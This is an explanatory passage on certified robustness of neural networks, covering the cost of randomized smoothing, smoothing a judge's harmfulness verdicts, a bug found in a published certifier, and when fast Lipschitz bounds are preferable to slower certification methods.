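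On four A100 graphics processors, processing up to 50 noisy copies took about 1.6 seconds, because the processors could handle them in parallel. Processing 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38 seconds. The average radius with 100 copies was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 and half the radius with 10,000. A busy service would save less time by running copies in parallel, since those processors could otherwise be handling other users' requests.

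Seferis and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid when the judge makes mistakes, provided that its error rate is below one half and it is equally likely to err in either direction. Such errors only move the votes closer to an even split, which shrinks the certified radius. If the judge errs in only one direction, smoothing could certify the wrong verdict. For example, if 60% of the responses are harmful and the judge passes 30% of those as harmless, it will call 58% of all responses harmless. Even if the majority verdict is correct, individual responses can be unsafe, so the system still has to choose which one to show.

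All these systems also depend on correct software. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in a published certifier that could make it compute far too small a Lipschitz constant. The paper's tests found adversarial examples at a distance of 1.58 for 8,682 test inputs that the certifier had certified as robust at that distance. An attacker could exploit such a bug by publishing a model that wrongly passes other people's robustness checks. A certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness avoids this problem, and the paper's certifier also avoids floating-point errors.

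### When a fast formula is better than a larger radius

A deployer who checks every input needs the result before the system has to act. For video or driving, this can mean within a tenth of a second, which is too short to classify thousands of noisy copies of the input on ordinary hardware. Mangal and colleagues favour Lipschitz formulas for this reason.

Speed also matters more when the formula's radius already exceeds the attacker's budget. If ε is 0.1 and the formula certifies a radius of 0.15, a slower method that certifies 0.4 leads to the same decision. The deployer can run the formula first and use the slower method only on inputs the formula fails to certify. Those inputs are especially worth the extra computation when a wrong rejection has serious consequences. If the formula takes 0.1 seconds and certifies 80% of inputs, and the slower method takes 60 seconds, the average is about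 12 seconds per input instead of 60.

When a Lipschitz formula fails, another method can take over only if it certifies the same classifier. Linear bound propagation and exact search can do this because they apply to the original network, as the formula does. Smoothing cannot simply take over, because its certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which may give a different label.

Faster methods are usually better for training too, since the program has to compute a bound for every batch of images. Slower methods make more sense when an organisation audits a model before release, or makes a few important decisions that can each wait a minute. If the attacker's budget is far larger than both radii, neither method certifies anything useful, and the deployer has to rely on defences without a guarantee or restrict what attackers can change.
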